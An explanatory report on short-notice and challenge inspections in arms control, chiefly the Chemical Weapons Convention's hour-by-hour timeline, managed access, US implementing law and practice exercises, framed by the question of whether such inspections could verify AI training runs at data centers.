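# Challenge inspections and short-notice verification in arms control, and whether they could work for AI data centers

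## What a short-notice inspection is and how its speed is measured

A short-notice inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors that begins within hours or days of the host government learning of it. Several arms control agreements provide for such visits to check that a state is keeping a promise, such as to destroy its chemical weapons or stay under an agreed number of missiles. The inspectors come at a time, and often to a place, that the state did not choose.

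The broadest right of this kind is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Any member state can request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, confirmed in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) that no member had requested one since the treaty entered into force. Members have suspected violations during that time. On April 14, 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, a US-led coalition bombed sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argued that the coalition should have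 requested a challenge inspection instead.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 contains a similar right, but no state can use it yet. The treaty has 187 signatories, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the body that prepares for the treaty's entry into force. But it takes effect only 180 days after 44 specified states have all ratified it, and some of them have not.

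Other fast inspections did take place in Iraq, in Europe in the last years of the Cold War, and at American and Russian missile bases. Why did governments use some of these rights but not the most powerful one? Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence also raise the practical question of whether inspectors working to such timetables could reach a data center while the activity they want to check is still going on.

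### Why notice matters

A government that knows inspectors are coming can truck equipment away, wash out a reaction vessel or delete files. How much a day's warning helps it hide a violation depends on the evidence. Deleting a file takes seconds, but chemical residues are harder to remove because they soak into soil and drains. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water at the edge of a site. An underground nuclear explosion leaves a cavity and broken rock that nobody can restore, although the aftershocks fade and the radioactive gases that provide the best evidence decay within weeks or months.

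An honest government also needs warning, because its sites may hold secrets unrelated to a ban on nerve gas, such as a chemical plant's trade secrets or a military base's codes. The part of the chemical treaty's Verification Annex titled *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* allows the host to remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computer systems before inspectors come through. That work takes hours, and a cheating government would use the same hours to hide evidence. From outside the site, the two kinds of preparation can look alike.

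Treaty drafters have therefore had to compromise, and no length of notice is right for every kind of evidence. Inspectors can partly get around this problem by watching the exits before anyone goes in, so that the host can hide things inside but cannot easily drive them away. This helps with tanks of chemicals, but much less with data, which can leave through a cable.

### Routine, quota and challenge inspections

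A *routine inspection* is a visit to a site that the state has declared, and it implies no accusation. For example, an OPCW team might visit a declared chemical plant and compare what it finds with the government's paperwork. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes these visits as cooperative events in which the teams "do not adopt an investigative approach."

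A *quota inspection* is a short-notice visit that a state may make without giving a reason, up to a fixed number each year. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side could make up to 18 a year. Since neither had to voice a suspicion and both expected to use their allowance, a visit caused little offense.

A *challenge inspection* is an inspection of any site in a country, declared or not, that takes place because another state suspects a violation. Suppose one government has satellite pictures suggesting that a warehouse abroad holds nerve agent, and asks the OPCW to look inside. That government is the *requesting state*, and the country with the warehouse is the *inspected state*. The satellites are part of the requesting state's *national technical means*, the usual term for a state's own ways of monitoring others, which also include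 seismic sensors. The test ban treaty's "on-site inspection" is effectively a challenge inspection under another name. One state requests it for a particular event in a particular place because it thinks another state may have set off a nuclear explosion.

The accusation has to come from a government. The OPCW's staff cannot open an investigation based on their own doubts, as OPCW (2025) reminded member states at a meeting that October. Governments that want answers without an inspection can file a request for clarification, which gives the other state ten days to explain. France and others did this in March 2026, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

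Agreements also differ in who sends the inspectors. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties almost always inspect each other (58 of 61 mechanisms). International bodies run only about a fifth of all the mechanisms, but they run 9 of the 13 challenge inspections. That sample is small, and it covers only what agreements provide for, which may differ from what happened in practice. Still, it seems natural that an accused state would rather admit an agency than its accuser. The chemical treaty also bars nationals of both states from the inspection team.

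### Getting through the gate

Inspectors enter the country at a *point of entry*, usually an airport or border post that the host has named in advance, such as the capital's international airport. Most treaties count their main deadlines from the team's arrival there. The choice matters in a large country, and the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires each state to choose its points of entry so that a team can reach any inspection area from at least one of them within 24 hours.

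From there the team travels to the *perimeter*, the boundary of the site. The requesting state draws a proposed perimeter on a map. The inspected state can offer an alternative, and the two sides may argue for days before one becomes final.

Inside the perimeter, inspectors usually work under *managed access*, which means they negotiate the terms of entry with the host. The host may cover or withhold secrets unrelated to the treaty, but must try to address the inspectors' concern by some other means. For example, a host that won't let anyone walk through a room might let one inspector look in from the doorway. Managed access makes a right to go anywhere tolerable to governments with secrets to keep, but it also means that a team can enter on time and still see very little.

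### Blocking votes and approving votes

The chemical treaty and the test ban treaty each have an *Executive Council*, a smaller body of member states. A challenge inspection under the chemical treaty goes ahead unless the 41-member council votes to stop it, while an on-site inspection under the test ban treaty needs the approval of the 51-member council.

With a *blocking vote*, the inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it. Article IX of the chemical treaty, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives the council 12 hours to reject a request it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Rejection requires three quarters of all council members, or 31 votes. With an *approving vote*, the inspection goes ahead only if the council agrees. The test ban treaty requires 30 votes in favor within 96 hours, according to the Centre for International Law's text of the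 *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

The difference is clearest when delegates abstain or cannot get instructions from home in time, which helps the accuser under the chemical treaty and the accused under the test ban. A request survives in the chemical council if 11 members decline to vote against it, but fails in the test ban council if 22 members decline to vote for it. Many smaller states would probably prefer not to take sides in a quarrel between large powers, so the default matters at least as much as the number of votes required.

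### A clock in four parts

"Short notice" can mean several things, and a treaty that is fast in one respect may be slow in another, so it helps to divide the time into four parts.

**Request to decision** runs from when a state requests an inspection until it is settled that the inspection will take place. If the inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to block it, this stage delays the inspectors very little, because preparations continue while the council deliberates. If the council must vote to approve the inspection, this stage can take days.

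**Notice to arrival** is the time from when the inspected state learns of the inspection until the team reaches the point of entry. The chemical treaty sets a minimum of 12 hours and no fixed maximum, but the team must come as fast as it can. Its speed depends on paperwork done years before. As of May 31, 2025, OPCW found that 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not designated any point of entry, and 20 had given no usable information about visas for inspectors.

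**Arrival to entry** covers the journey to the site, any dispute about the perimeter and the first negotiations over access. In a challenge inspection, the host has the most room to stall within the rules during this stage. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours for it.

The time from **end of inspection to report** matters because governments can't act on findings until they receive them, and a finding that arrives a month late may describe a situation that no longer exists. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls for a preliminary report within 72 hours of the team's return to base and a final report within 30 days of the end of the inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the annex.

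The visit itself falls between the third and fourth parts. The chemical treaty limits it to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more, while the test ban treaty allows 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 more days.

The most useful single figure for comparing treaties is the *time to access*, which runs from notifying the inspected state to the moment inspectors may enter the site. Under the chemical treaty, this is 12 hours of notice plus at most 108 hours after arrival, for a maximum of 120 hours, or five days, if the team lands as soon as the rules permit. A later arrival adds to the total, and the wait is much shorter at sites the state has already declared.

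When a council must first approve an inspection, warning time has to be measured from the request. Under the test ban treaty, the accused government learns of the request within six hours, long before the council votes, so the time the council spends deliberating also counts as warning. The team must reach the point of entry within six days of the request and start work in the inspection area within 72 hours after that, which gives the government up to nine days in total.

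### The terms needed for AI

A *data center* is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. A *training run* is the continuous computation that produces an AI model from data. The speed of an inspection could matter because a training run has a beginning and an end. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size. A data center that performs 10 billion billion (10<sup>19</sup>) operations a second takes about eleven and a half days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A *compute threshold* is a number of FLOP above which an agreement would forbid a training run or require its owner to declare it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is a law and not an arms control treaty, set a threshold for declaration at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

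### The mechanisms side by side

Four other arrangements are worth considering alongside the two challenge inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and in many countries it has a right of "complementary access" to places it does not routinely inspect. The United Nations Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The Stockholm Document of 1986 let states in Europe and North America inspect one another's military activities. New START, which expired in February 2026, let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces.

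| Mechanism | Who may trigger it | Who can stop it | Time to access | Ever used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | Any member state | Executive Council, by 31 of 41 votes | Up to 5 days, if the team arrives 12 hours after notice | No, as of July 2025 |
| Test ban treaty, on-site inspection | Any member state, once the treaty is in force | Executive Council, by failing to give 30 of 51 votes | Up to 9 days from the request | Not yet available |
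| IAEA complementary access | The IAEA | No council vote | 24 hours' notice, or 2 hours at a site the inspectors are already visiting | Yes, regularly |
| UN inspections in Iraq | The UN inspectors | The Security Council, which set their mandate | No notice required | Yes, 1991–1998 and 2002–2003 |
| Stockholm Document | Any participating state | Nobody, within a yearly quota | 36 hours from request to entry into the country | Yes, from 1987 |
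| New START | The United States or Russia | Nobody, within a yearly quota | 32 hours' notice before arrival, then travel to the site | Yes, 2011–2020 |

The times are not directly comparable because the agreements measure different things. The five and nine days are the longest that a host may make a punctual team wait, while the IAEA and New START figures are the minimum notice that inspectors must give. The Stockholm figure covers only the time up to the border. Even so, the gap between hours and days is real. The test ban treaty is not in force, so the chemical treaty is the only case in which states could have used a right to inspect and did not. The last column therefore does not prove that governments use fast inspections and neglect slow ones.

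## The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention's five-day limit is what remains of a much more aggressive American proposal. US Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva on April 18, 1984, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. The draft centered on inspections at "any time, any place," with no right of refusal. Smithson recalled in *Still Rudderless* (1999), a critical review of the treaty's first two years, that the idea shocked other governments. Until then they had relied on satellites and other national technical means to monitor arms control agreements, and the two superpowers had not yet exchanged even routine inspections.

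The slogan was broader than the 1984 draft, which, according to a U.S. Army article from the years of negotiation, provided for unimpeded access to places that a state's government controlled. Under that wording, a private chemical plant in Texas might have escaped inspection, while a state-owned plant in the Soviet Union would not have.

The United States later backed away from its "any time, anywhere" demand, partly because of legal problems at home. A 1991 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, a Pentagon body, found that inspections of American facilities posed "unprecedented legal difficulties" and suggested that the United States might need to change its negotiating position to comply with its Constitution. In July of that year, the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan made a joint proposal on challenge inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC timeline*.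 The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper opposing the treaty, lists dropping the "any time, anywhere" demand among the American concessions that sped up the talks.

Delegations were still far apart in 1992. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), which the chairman of the talks issued that June, lists their positions. Some would give an accused state only a few hours to prepare, others would give it 72 or 144 hours, and one proposal allowed six months. Some wanted nearly unrestricted access, while others wanted the right to limit inspectors to a flight over the site in exceptional cases. The chairman's compromise was a maximum of 120 hours and managed access.

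Some delegations also wanted quotas, to protect states and the inspectorate from too many requests. Others objected that quotas would make challenge inspections a normal means of verification, when they were meant for exceptional cases. The draft left quotas out. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the concern about too many requests now looks misplaced.

### Asking for an inspection

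Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a government that suspects another of making nerve agent can first ask the OPCW's Director-General whether the staff could act immediately. It doesn't have to say whom it suspects. If no team is free, it can wait and keep its suspicion to itself.

The formal request goes to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must contain:

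- the state to be inspected and the point of entry;
- the size and type of the site;
- the suspected violation, the treaty provisions it concerns and the information behind the suspicion;
- the name of any observer the requesting state wants to send.

The requesting state must supply "all appropriate information," but the U.S. government, in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, interprets this as allowing that state to withhold sensitive intelligence. The U.S. also holds that the requesting state does not have to ask the accused state for an explanation first, though members have disputed this.

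The Director-General has one hour to acknowledge the request. The Director-General also checks that it is complete, helps the requesting state fix any gaps and begins assembling a team.

The list above doesn't include the site's location. The requesting state can keep it secret until the OPCW has to pass it on, at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival at the point of entry. The accused state normally learns of the request only then, possibly days after it was made, as the U.S. government points out. If the accused state sits on the Executive Council, it learns of the request immediately, but it still doesn't know which site to clear of evidence.

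The notice also includes the inspectors' names and when and how they will arrive. By this stage the host can no longer object to individual inspectors, as it could when the OPCW circulated the list of people eligible for challenge inspections.

### Twelve hours to stop it

The council's 12-hour blocking vote was a compromise. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the council to decide whether each inspection should take place, while the United States and others wanted inspections to be automatic. According to the Conference on Disarmament, one group proposed that the council decide by two-thirds majority, and others proposed that it could stop a request only by consensus.

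Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may take part in the decision, but blocking the inspection still requires the votes of three quarters of all 41 council members. If both states sit on the council, opponents therefore need 31 of the remaining 39 votes, and nine abstentions are enough to let the inspection go ahead.

Secrecy also helps the requesting state. It can withhold the site's location for more than 12 hours, so the council may have to vote knowing the accusation and the type of site but not where it is. A member could not then object that the requesting state had picked a particular base to spy on. The U.S. government says the short deadline and the large majority "could make it difficult to stop an inspection," which seems to understate the difficulty.

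### Drawing the perimeter

The main countdown starts when the inspectors land. At the point of entry, they show the host their mandate, which includes a map of the perimeter the requesting state wants. The perimeter must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. Without this rule, a requesting state could draw the perimeter along a building's walls and force entry by invoking the host's duty to give access within the perimeter.

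The host has until 24 hours after the inspectors arrive to accept the line or propose another. Its alternative must enclose the whole of the requested area and should normally run close to it. The word "should" gives the host some leeway. The United States reads the rule as ultimately letting the host draw its line wherever it likes, as long as the requested area lies inside. The U.S. government valued this freedom partly because a line along public land would avoid legal trouble over foreigners working on private property.

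By hour 36, the host must bring the team to the perimeter, even if the two sides haven't agreed where it should be. If they haven't, they can negotiate there for up to 72 more hours, after which the host's alternative perimeter becomes final.

The annex also requires the host to let the inspectors inside the *requested* perimeter by hour 108, whichever perimeter has become final. A host that refuses to agree on a perimeter thus gains time and distance, but it cannot lawfully keep the team off the site. The distance matters because, until they enter, inspectors must work within a band 50 meters wide outside the perimeter, so a wider perimeter puts their air and soil samples farther from the suspect building.

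### Watching the exits

Within 12 hours of the team's landing, the host must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the requested area by land, air or water. It can keep traffic logs, take photographs or film the gates, or let some of the inspectors travel ahead of the team to do this themselves. When the team reaches the perimeter, the host hands over its records and the inspectors take over the monitoring.

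The team lands 12 hours after the notice at the earliest, and the host has another 12 hours before it must log anything. A government can therefore drive trucks out without recording them for a full day after learning which site is under suspicion. For up to another day, the only records may be its own. The U.S. government says the host's log is meant to record, and "possibly discourage," the removal of evidence. The log probably does more to help an honest host show that nothing left than to catch a dishonest one.

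Once in place, the inspectors may film the exits, go under escort to any part of the perimeter and inspect departing vehicles under managed access. Several things may still pass unsearched:

- people, whether entering or leaving;
- all vehicles entering;
- personal passenger vehicles leaving, which the United States takes to include small trucks and recreational vehicles that individuals own.

The right has limits even for commercial and military vehicles. American negotiators insisted on the phrase "vehicular traffic" instead of "vehicles" so that inspectors would have no right to search each one. These rules would make it hard to drive out a tanker of nerve agent, but an employee could carry documents or a small sample out in a bag.

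### Adding up the hours

The timeline below shows the slowest schedule the Convention allows for an undeclared site whose host disputes the perimeter. It assumes that notice arrives at 8 a.m. on a Monday and the team lands as early as allowed.

| Latest moment for each step | Hours after landing | Hours after notice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, naming the site | −12 | 0 | Monday, 8 a.m. |
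| Team lands at the point of entry | 0 | 12 | Monday, 8 p.m. |
| Host begins logging exits | 12 | 24 | Tuesday, 8 a.m. |
| Host proposes another perimeter | 24 | 36 | Tuesday, 8 p.m. |
| Team reaches the perimeter and takes over the watch | 36 | 48 | Wednesday, 8 a.m. |
| Perimeter talks end and inspectors enter | 108 | 120 | Saturday, 8 a.m. |
| Inspection ends | 192 | 204 | Tuesday of the next week, 8 p.m. |

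After the five-day wait (12 + 108 = 120 hours), the inspection can last up to 84 hours, for a total of up to 204 hours, or eight and a half days.

Inspectors can enter a site sooner if the state has already declared it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) lists the maximum times for each kind of site. The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that would escort inspectors around private American plants.

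| Site and perimeter | Entry, hours after landing | Entry, hours after notice | End, hours after notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared site, requested perimeter accepted | 27 | 39 | 123 |
| Declared site, alternative perimeter accepted on arrival | 39 | 51 | 135 |
| Undeclared site | 108 | 120 | 204 |

The 27 hours consist of 24 hours to bring the team to the perimeter and at most three for a briefing. With an alternative perimeter, the journey may take until hour 36. According to the U.S. government, the faster track was meant to ensure that a challenge inspection never gives a declared plant more warning than a routine one. Routine inspections give these plants 39 to 123 hours' notice before entry.

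"Declared" here covers only storage, production and destruction sites for chemical weapons, and plants that handle the chemicals on the treaty's control lists. It excludes the many ordinary organic chemical plants that states also report to the OPCW. Even when a plant qualifies, the fast track applies only to the plant itself, so a hidden laboratory elsewhere on the same industrial site would get the slow track.

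At an undeclared site, accepting the perimeter does not bring the deadline for entry forward. The chairman's note of June 1992 suggests otherwise. It gave the host up to 48 hours to prepare if it could comply fully with the request, which the chairman expected to be the normal case, and up to 120 hours if it could not. The treaty requires the host to get the team to the perimeter within 48 hours and to let it inside "as soon as possible," but the fixed deadline for entry is hour 108 in every case. A government that wanted to delay could accept the perimeter on Monday night and negotiate the terms of entry until Saturday morning.

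A later landing adds to all these figures, and practice inspections have met delays of their own.

### What managed access allows

Before entering, the inspectors hear a briefing from the site's staff and draw up a plan of the areas they want to see. The host can suggest changes, and the two sides then negotiate over each place and activity. Inspectors on a routine visit have general rights to interview staff, read records, take photographs and collect samples, but the U.S. government concludes that a challenge inspection team at an undeclared site needs the host's agreement for all of these.

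One measure a host may take to protect unrelated secrets is logging off computers. This hinders a search for nerve agent relatively little, because much of the evidence is in pipes, tanks and drains. It would hinder inspectors far more if the evidence were on the computers.

One less obvious measure may matter more to a chemical inspection. The host may limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products. This protects a company's recipes, but it could also hide a new agent, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not.

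The host may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which the inspectors choose. Suppose a depot has 20 identical bunkers and the team may open five. If only one bunker holds nerve agent, the team has a one-in-four chance of finding it. That chance might deter a cautious government, since it can't know in advance which bunkers the team will choose, but it is poor odds for settling an accusation.

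Despite these rights, the host must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion by other means, such as lifting part of a cover. It also may not invoke national security or its constitution to conceal a violation.

The ban on concealment works only if other governments are willing to draw conclusions from a refusal of access. The U.S. government notes that a state needs a legitimate reason for its restrictions but doesn't have to disclose it, and that the treaty doesn't define a "sensitive installation." An obligation to make "every reasonable effort" is also weaker than a duty to prove innocence. Inspectors cannot overrule a host that refuses access, but they can describe the refusal in their report, which must assess how much access and cooperation they received.

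The inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable and collect only facts relevant to the accusation.

### The accuser's observer

No citizen of the requesting state may serve on the inspection team, but that state can ask to send an observer, either one of its own nationals or someone from a third member state. Some delegations thought an observer would infringe their sovereignty, and the treaty requires the host's consent. The host should normally agree, and if it refuses, the final report must record the refusal.

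The observer may travel to the perimeter but may go inside only as far as the host permits. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings and consider the observer's recommendations, though they need not follow them. Throughout the visit, the observer may communicate with the requesting state's embassy using equipment the host must provide.

This last right lets the requesting state learn of findings much sooner than it would from the official reports. If the inspectors found a suspicious tank on Saturday afternoon, it could know that evening. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns American companies that the observer is not part of the inspection team and is not bound by the treaty's confidentiality rules. A company with trade secrets would therefore have good reason to keep the observer outside.

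### From the site to a decision

The inspection team reports its findings in writing in three stages. The preliminary report is due within 72 hours of the team's return and goes promptly to both states and the council. The inspected state must receive a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection, so that it can point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's staff decide which of the state's changes to accept before the 30-day deadline for the final version.

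On the slowest track, the preliminary report could therefore arrive up to 11.5 days after the notice, plus the team's travel time home, and the final report up to 38.5 days after the notice.

The Executive Council must review the final report as soon as it arrives and address whether a violation occurred, whether the request fell within the treaty's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right. The word "address" is another compromise, because some developing countries wanted an international body to rule on violations, while the United States and others wanted each state to judge for itself. The U.S. government holds that the council has no power under this provision to declare a state guilty. The Conference on Disarmament similarly explains that the procedure avoids a formal decision because the public might treat it as a verdict.

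Still, if the council concludes that further action is needed, it must take measures to correct the situation and make specific recommendations to the conference of all member states, which can consider penalties. If it suspects that the requesting state abused the process, it must examine whether that state should pay some of the costs. The treaty sets exact time limits for the earlier steps, which span more than a month, but no deadline for completing the review, so the outcome depends on how quickly governments can agree.

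### How the United States wrote it into law

The treaty's deadlines bind governments, but many suspect sites could belong to private companies. This was a particular difficulty for the United States, because the Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. The treaty allows for such cases by requiring a host to grant the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional obligations on searches and property. The U.S. government takes this to mean that it would not breach the treaty if its courts delayed or limited an inspection.

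The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, as current in April 2026, describes how a challenge inspection of a private plant would proceed. After the OPCW notifies Washington, American officials choose when to notify the owner. Their notice includes the evidence the OPCW supplied and may offer a free advance team to help the plant prepare. The owner has four hours to consent. If the owner doesn't consent in that time, the bureau helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant, whose terms govern the inspection.

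The warrant could be harder to get than approval for the inspection. At the OPCW, a request goes ahead unless 31 governments vote against it, and the requesting state can withhold its best intelligence. An American judge would want to see probable cause before issuing a criminal warrant, so a request that leaves out evidence to protect a foreign spy might satisfy the OPCW but not the judge.

The U.S. Code also makes it unlawful to willfully refuse, disrupt or delay an authorized inspection. But inspections require authorization from the U.S. National Authority, the government office responsible for the treaty. The Code's *Procedures for inspections* also puts research, pricing and personnel data off limits unless the treaty requires access to them.

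The most controversial provision, the U.S. Code's *National security exception* (2019), dates from 1998 and lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The treaty contains no such exception. It lets a host protect national security through managed access, for example by covering equipment, but the US government acknowledges in its analysis that a state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. A president who used the power to turn a team away would almost certainly put the United States in breach of the treaty.

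Clinton administration officials defended the clause as standard language against frivolous requests, or as harmless because no president would use it. Smithson rejected both arguments, writing that the treaty already had ways to deter and punish abuse, and that even an unused exemption would invite other governments to copy it. She had some evidence that copying was likely. The same American law forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis, and by 1999 two other countries had told the head of the OPCW that they would adopt that ban.

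## What practice challenge inspections showed

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so exercises are the only direct evidence of how the chemical treaty's inspection deadlines would work in practice. By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had held trial inspections, some with OPCW representatives (Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

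A trial can show whether a team can find its way around an unfamiliar site in 84 hours and whether the host can protect its secrets while answering questions. It is much weaker evidence of how a guilty government would behave, because the host has agreed to the visit and presumably has no nerve agent to hide. The early trials also used teams of only about ten people, and a large military base or chemical plant could need many more.

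### The British trials

Trials at British government sites mainly tested ways to protect national security and intelligence secrets. John Walker of the British Foreign Office concluded from them that a host can give some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if it prepares the site carefully. That should ease the fear that a challenge inspection would force a government to expose everything. But that access may be only a look through a doorway, so the finding is more reassuring for hosts than for accusers.

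Walker also advised hosts to meet the inspectors twice a day, and to find the right answer to a question instead of guessing. When hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected that they were being led. Being heavy-handed also backfired in one British exercise. The person playing the accuser's observer had instructions to collect intelligence, and the host confined this observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer called a press conference and accused the host of hiding essential information.

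Walker reminded inspectors that the 84 hours include nights and meals. He told them to visit only areas of concern, follow paper trails and not let using their equipment become the focus of the mission.

### A fictional inspection, step by step

In May 2002 the Monterey Institute of International Studies, an American graduate school, brought 28 experts from eight countries to Washington to consider what a much larger inspection would involve. They included an official from the OPCW's inspectorate and a former UN weapons inspector. The group talked through a scenario by Thomas Cataldo of the US Defense Department and did not visit a site. In the scenario, the United States accuses an invented country of making chemical weapons at a 700-acre chemical complex with about 50 structures and 600 workers.

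| Event in the scenario | Date and time | Hours after notice |
|---|---|---|
| Request reaches the OPCW | Monday, July 1, 7:45 a.m. | −20 |
| Executive Council meets | Monday, 1 p.m. | −15 |
| Host receives notice | Tuesday, 4 a.m. | 0 |
| Advance team of four lands | Tuesday, 5 p.m. | 13 |
| Host proposes another perimeter | Wednesday, 9 a.m. | 29 |
| Last inspectors land | Wednesday, 6:47 p.m. | 39 |
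| Perimeter agreed, equipment checks done | Wednesday, 9 p.m. | 41 |
| Team reaches the site | Thursday, 2 a.m. | 46 |
| Briefing ends | Thursday, 5 a.m. | 49 |
| Inspectors enter | Sunday, July 7, 5 a.m. | 121 |
| Inspection ends | Wednesday, July 10, 5 p.m. | 205 |

The scenario's author chose the flight times and the host's behavior, so the table is an informed guess and not a measurement.

Opponents lacked the votes to block the inspection, so the council meeting caused no delay. The experts doubted that the OPCW could gather the delegates within 12 hours, since many worked in Brussels rather than The Hague. Absences would only have helped the state requesting the inspection, though.

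Air travel was a bigger problem. The OPCW estimated that it needed 30 inspectors. Only two airlines flew to the country each day, with room for ten inspectors per flight, and no charter or military aircraft was available, so the team had to split up over four flights. The OPCW owns no aircraft and had found both buying and chartering too expensive. An unscheduled charter would also need visas for its crew and permission from the countries along its route.

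Sending four people ahead got the team in about a day sooner, because the 108-hour countdown to entry began when they landed rather than when the last arrivals did. But the host kept the advance team near the airport until all the inspectors and equipment had arrived, so nobody from the OPCW was watching the gates. The experts noted that the treaty did not oblige the host to let the four go to the site before the rest. They also thought an advance team should have one person for each entrance plus one more, which would have meant five people for this site's four gates.

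The equipment weighed six metric tons. The experts estimated that a host who insisted on checking the maker and model number of every item could take four to six hours. Unpacking and testing the team's laboratory at the site would take about as long again.

Perimeter talks went fairly quickly. The host proposed a wider boundary, and an hour later OPCW headquarters told the team to accept it if the line ran along the other bank of a river. The host agreed that evening. The experts expected real disputes to arise from small details, such as a faxed map that doesn't show which side of a road the line follows. They also saw a risk in accepting a wide boundary to save time, because a larger area has more places to hide objects taken out of the suspect building.

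By 5 a.m. on Thursday the two sides had settled the perimeter and the team had heard its briefing. The host then invoked the 108-hour limit and kept the inspectors outside for three more days. Those days made up 72 of the 121 hours between notice and entry, and neither travel nor negotiation required them. Without that wait, on these assumptions, a team of 30 could have entered a large, remote site about two days after notice. The US Defense Department regarded the 108 hours as an absolute right, although others disputed that. If the department was right, the treaty's text caused most of the delay, rather than practical difficulties.

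### Gates, samples and locked rooms

During a trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. That was sensible for a search for bulk chemicals, but would not be for a search for documents. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered the alternative of letting the host monitor its own gates "utterly lacking in credibility."

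A team of 30 would have only about ten people inspecting at any moment, because the experts envisaged a daily cycle of eight hours of inspecting, eight of reporting and support work, and eight of rest. The experts also wanted three or four groups of two or three people, six to twelve in all, to watch the gates and important buildings around the clock. On those figures, guarding the site could occupy most of the people on duty, and a team of ten, as in the early trials, could not do it at all.

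Inspectors also have to ration their samples. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyze at most five to seven on site. To have results before leaving, the team should take them at least 48 hours before the 84-hour inspection ends. In the scenario, the inspectors did not ask to sample some suspicious drums until the last day, and the host refused. It let them test waste water instead, using "blinding" software that hides part of the result to protect trade secrets. At the strictest setting, the software reports only whether a chemical from the treaty's most restricted list is present, and the chemist cannot tell whether the machine is working properly.

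The host sent the workers home, supposedly to make access easier, which left the plant manager as the only employee on site. Some doors stayed shut for a while because nobody could find the keys. In the research laboratory, the host let the team into five of the 15 rooms, drawn at random, and all five were empty. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area, but the host refused to open it because the draw had not selected it. Some of the experts objected that random selection suits identical bunkers but not a laboratory, where each room may have a different use. Several said the inspectors should have walked through the whole building with the doors open before choosing their five rooms.

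The inspectors' skills also limited what they could learn. At a mock inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three quarters of what they heard. The OPCW did not recruit forensic computing experts, so a team could examine hard disks only as far as its members' knowledge allowed.

The fictional inspection found no banned chemicals and left several questions open. The host demanded compensation for a "frivolous" accusation. The experts thought an unclear result was likely in practice, because a guilty government would sooner bar inspectors from a building than let them find filled chemical shells. They concluded that a team could realistically hope to find only a hint of a violation, a "whiff of cordite," rather than proof.

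### Exercises since 2002

The OPCW went on to practice with larger teams. From October 31 to November 4, 2011, it sent 25 inspectors to a chemical facility in Thailand for its sixth field exercise, after earlier ones in Brazil, the United Kingdom, Germany and the Netherlands. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced it as the first in Asia. The announcement gave the exercise's purpose as keeping inspectors prepared, but it came too early to include any findings.

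In later training, the OPCW practiced parts of an inspection separately. In December 2017 it rehearsed a short-notice deployment for an emergency assistance mission, which involves many of the same steps, and used the results to draw up a list of improvements. It held two workshops on challenge inspections in early 2019, followed in May by a table-top exercise, in which staff talk through a scenario. British officials helped run both workshops and the table-top exercise. The OPCW told member states that the table-top exercise had tested analysis and decision-making, but did not say how well the participants did.

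After its experience on recent missions, the OPCW adopted a "leaner team" approach, which favors smaller teams than the 30 inspectors estimated in 2002. It could assemble these teams faster and with less disruption to routine work. Smaller teams would ease the problem of scarce airline seats but worsen the shortage of people at the gates.

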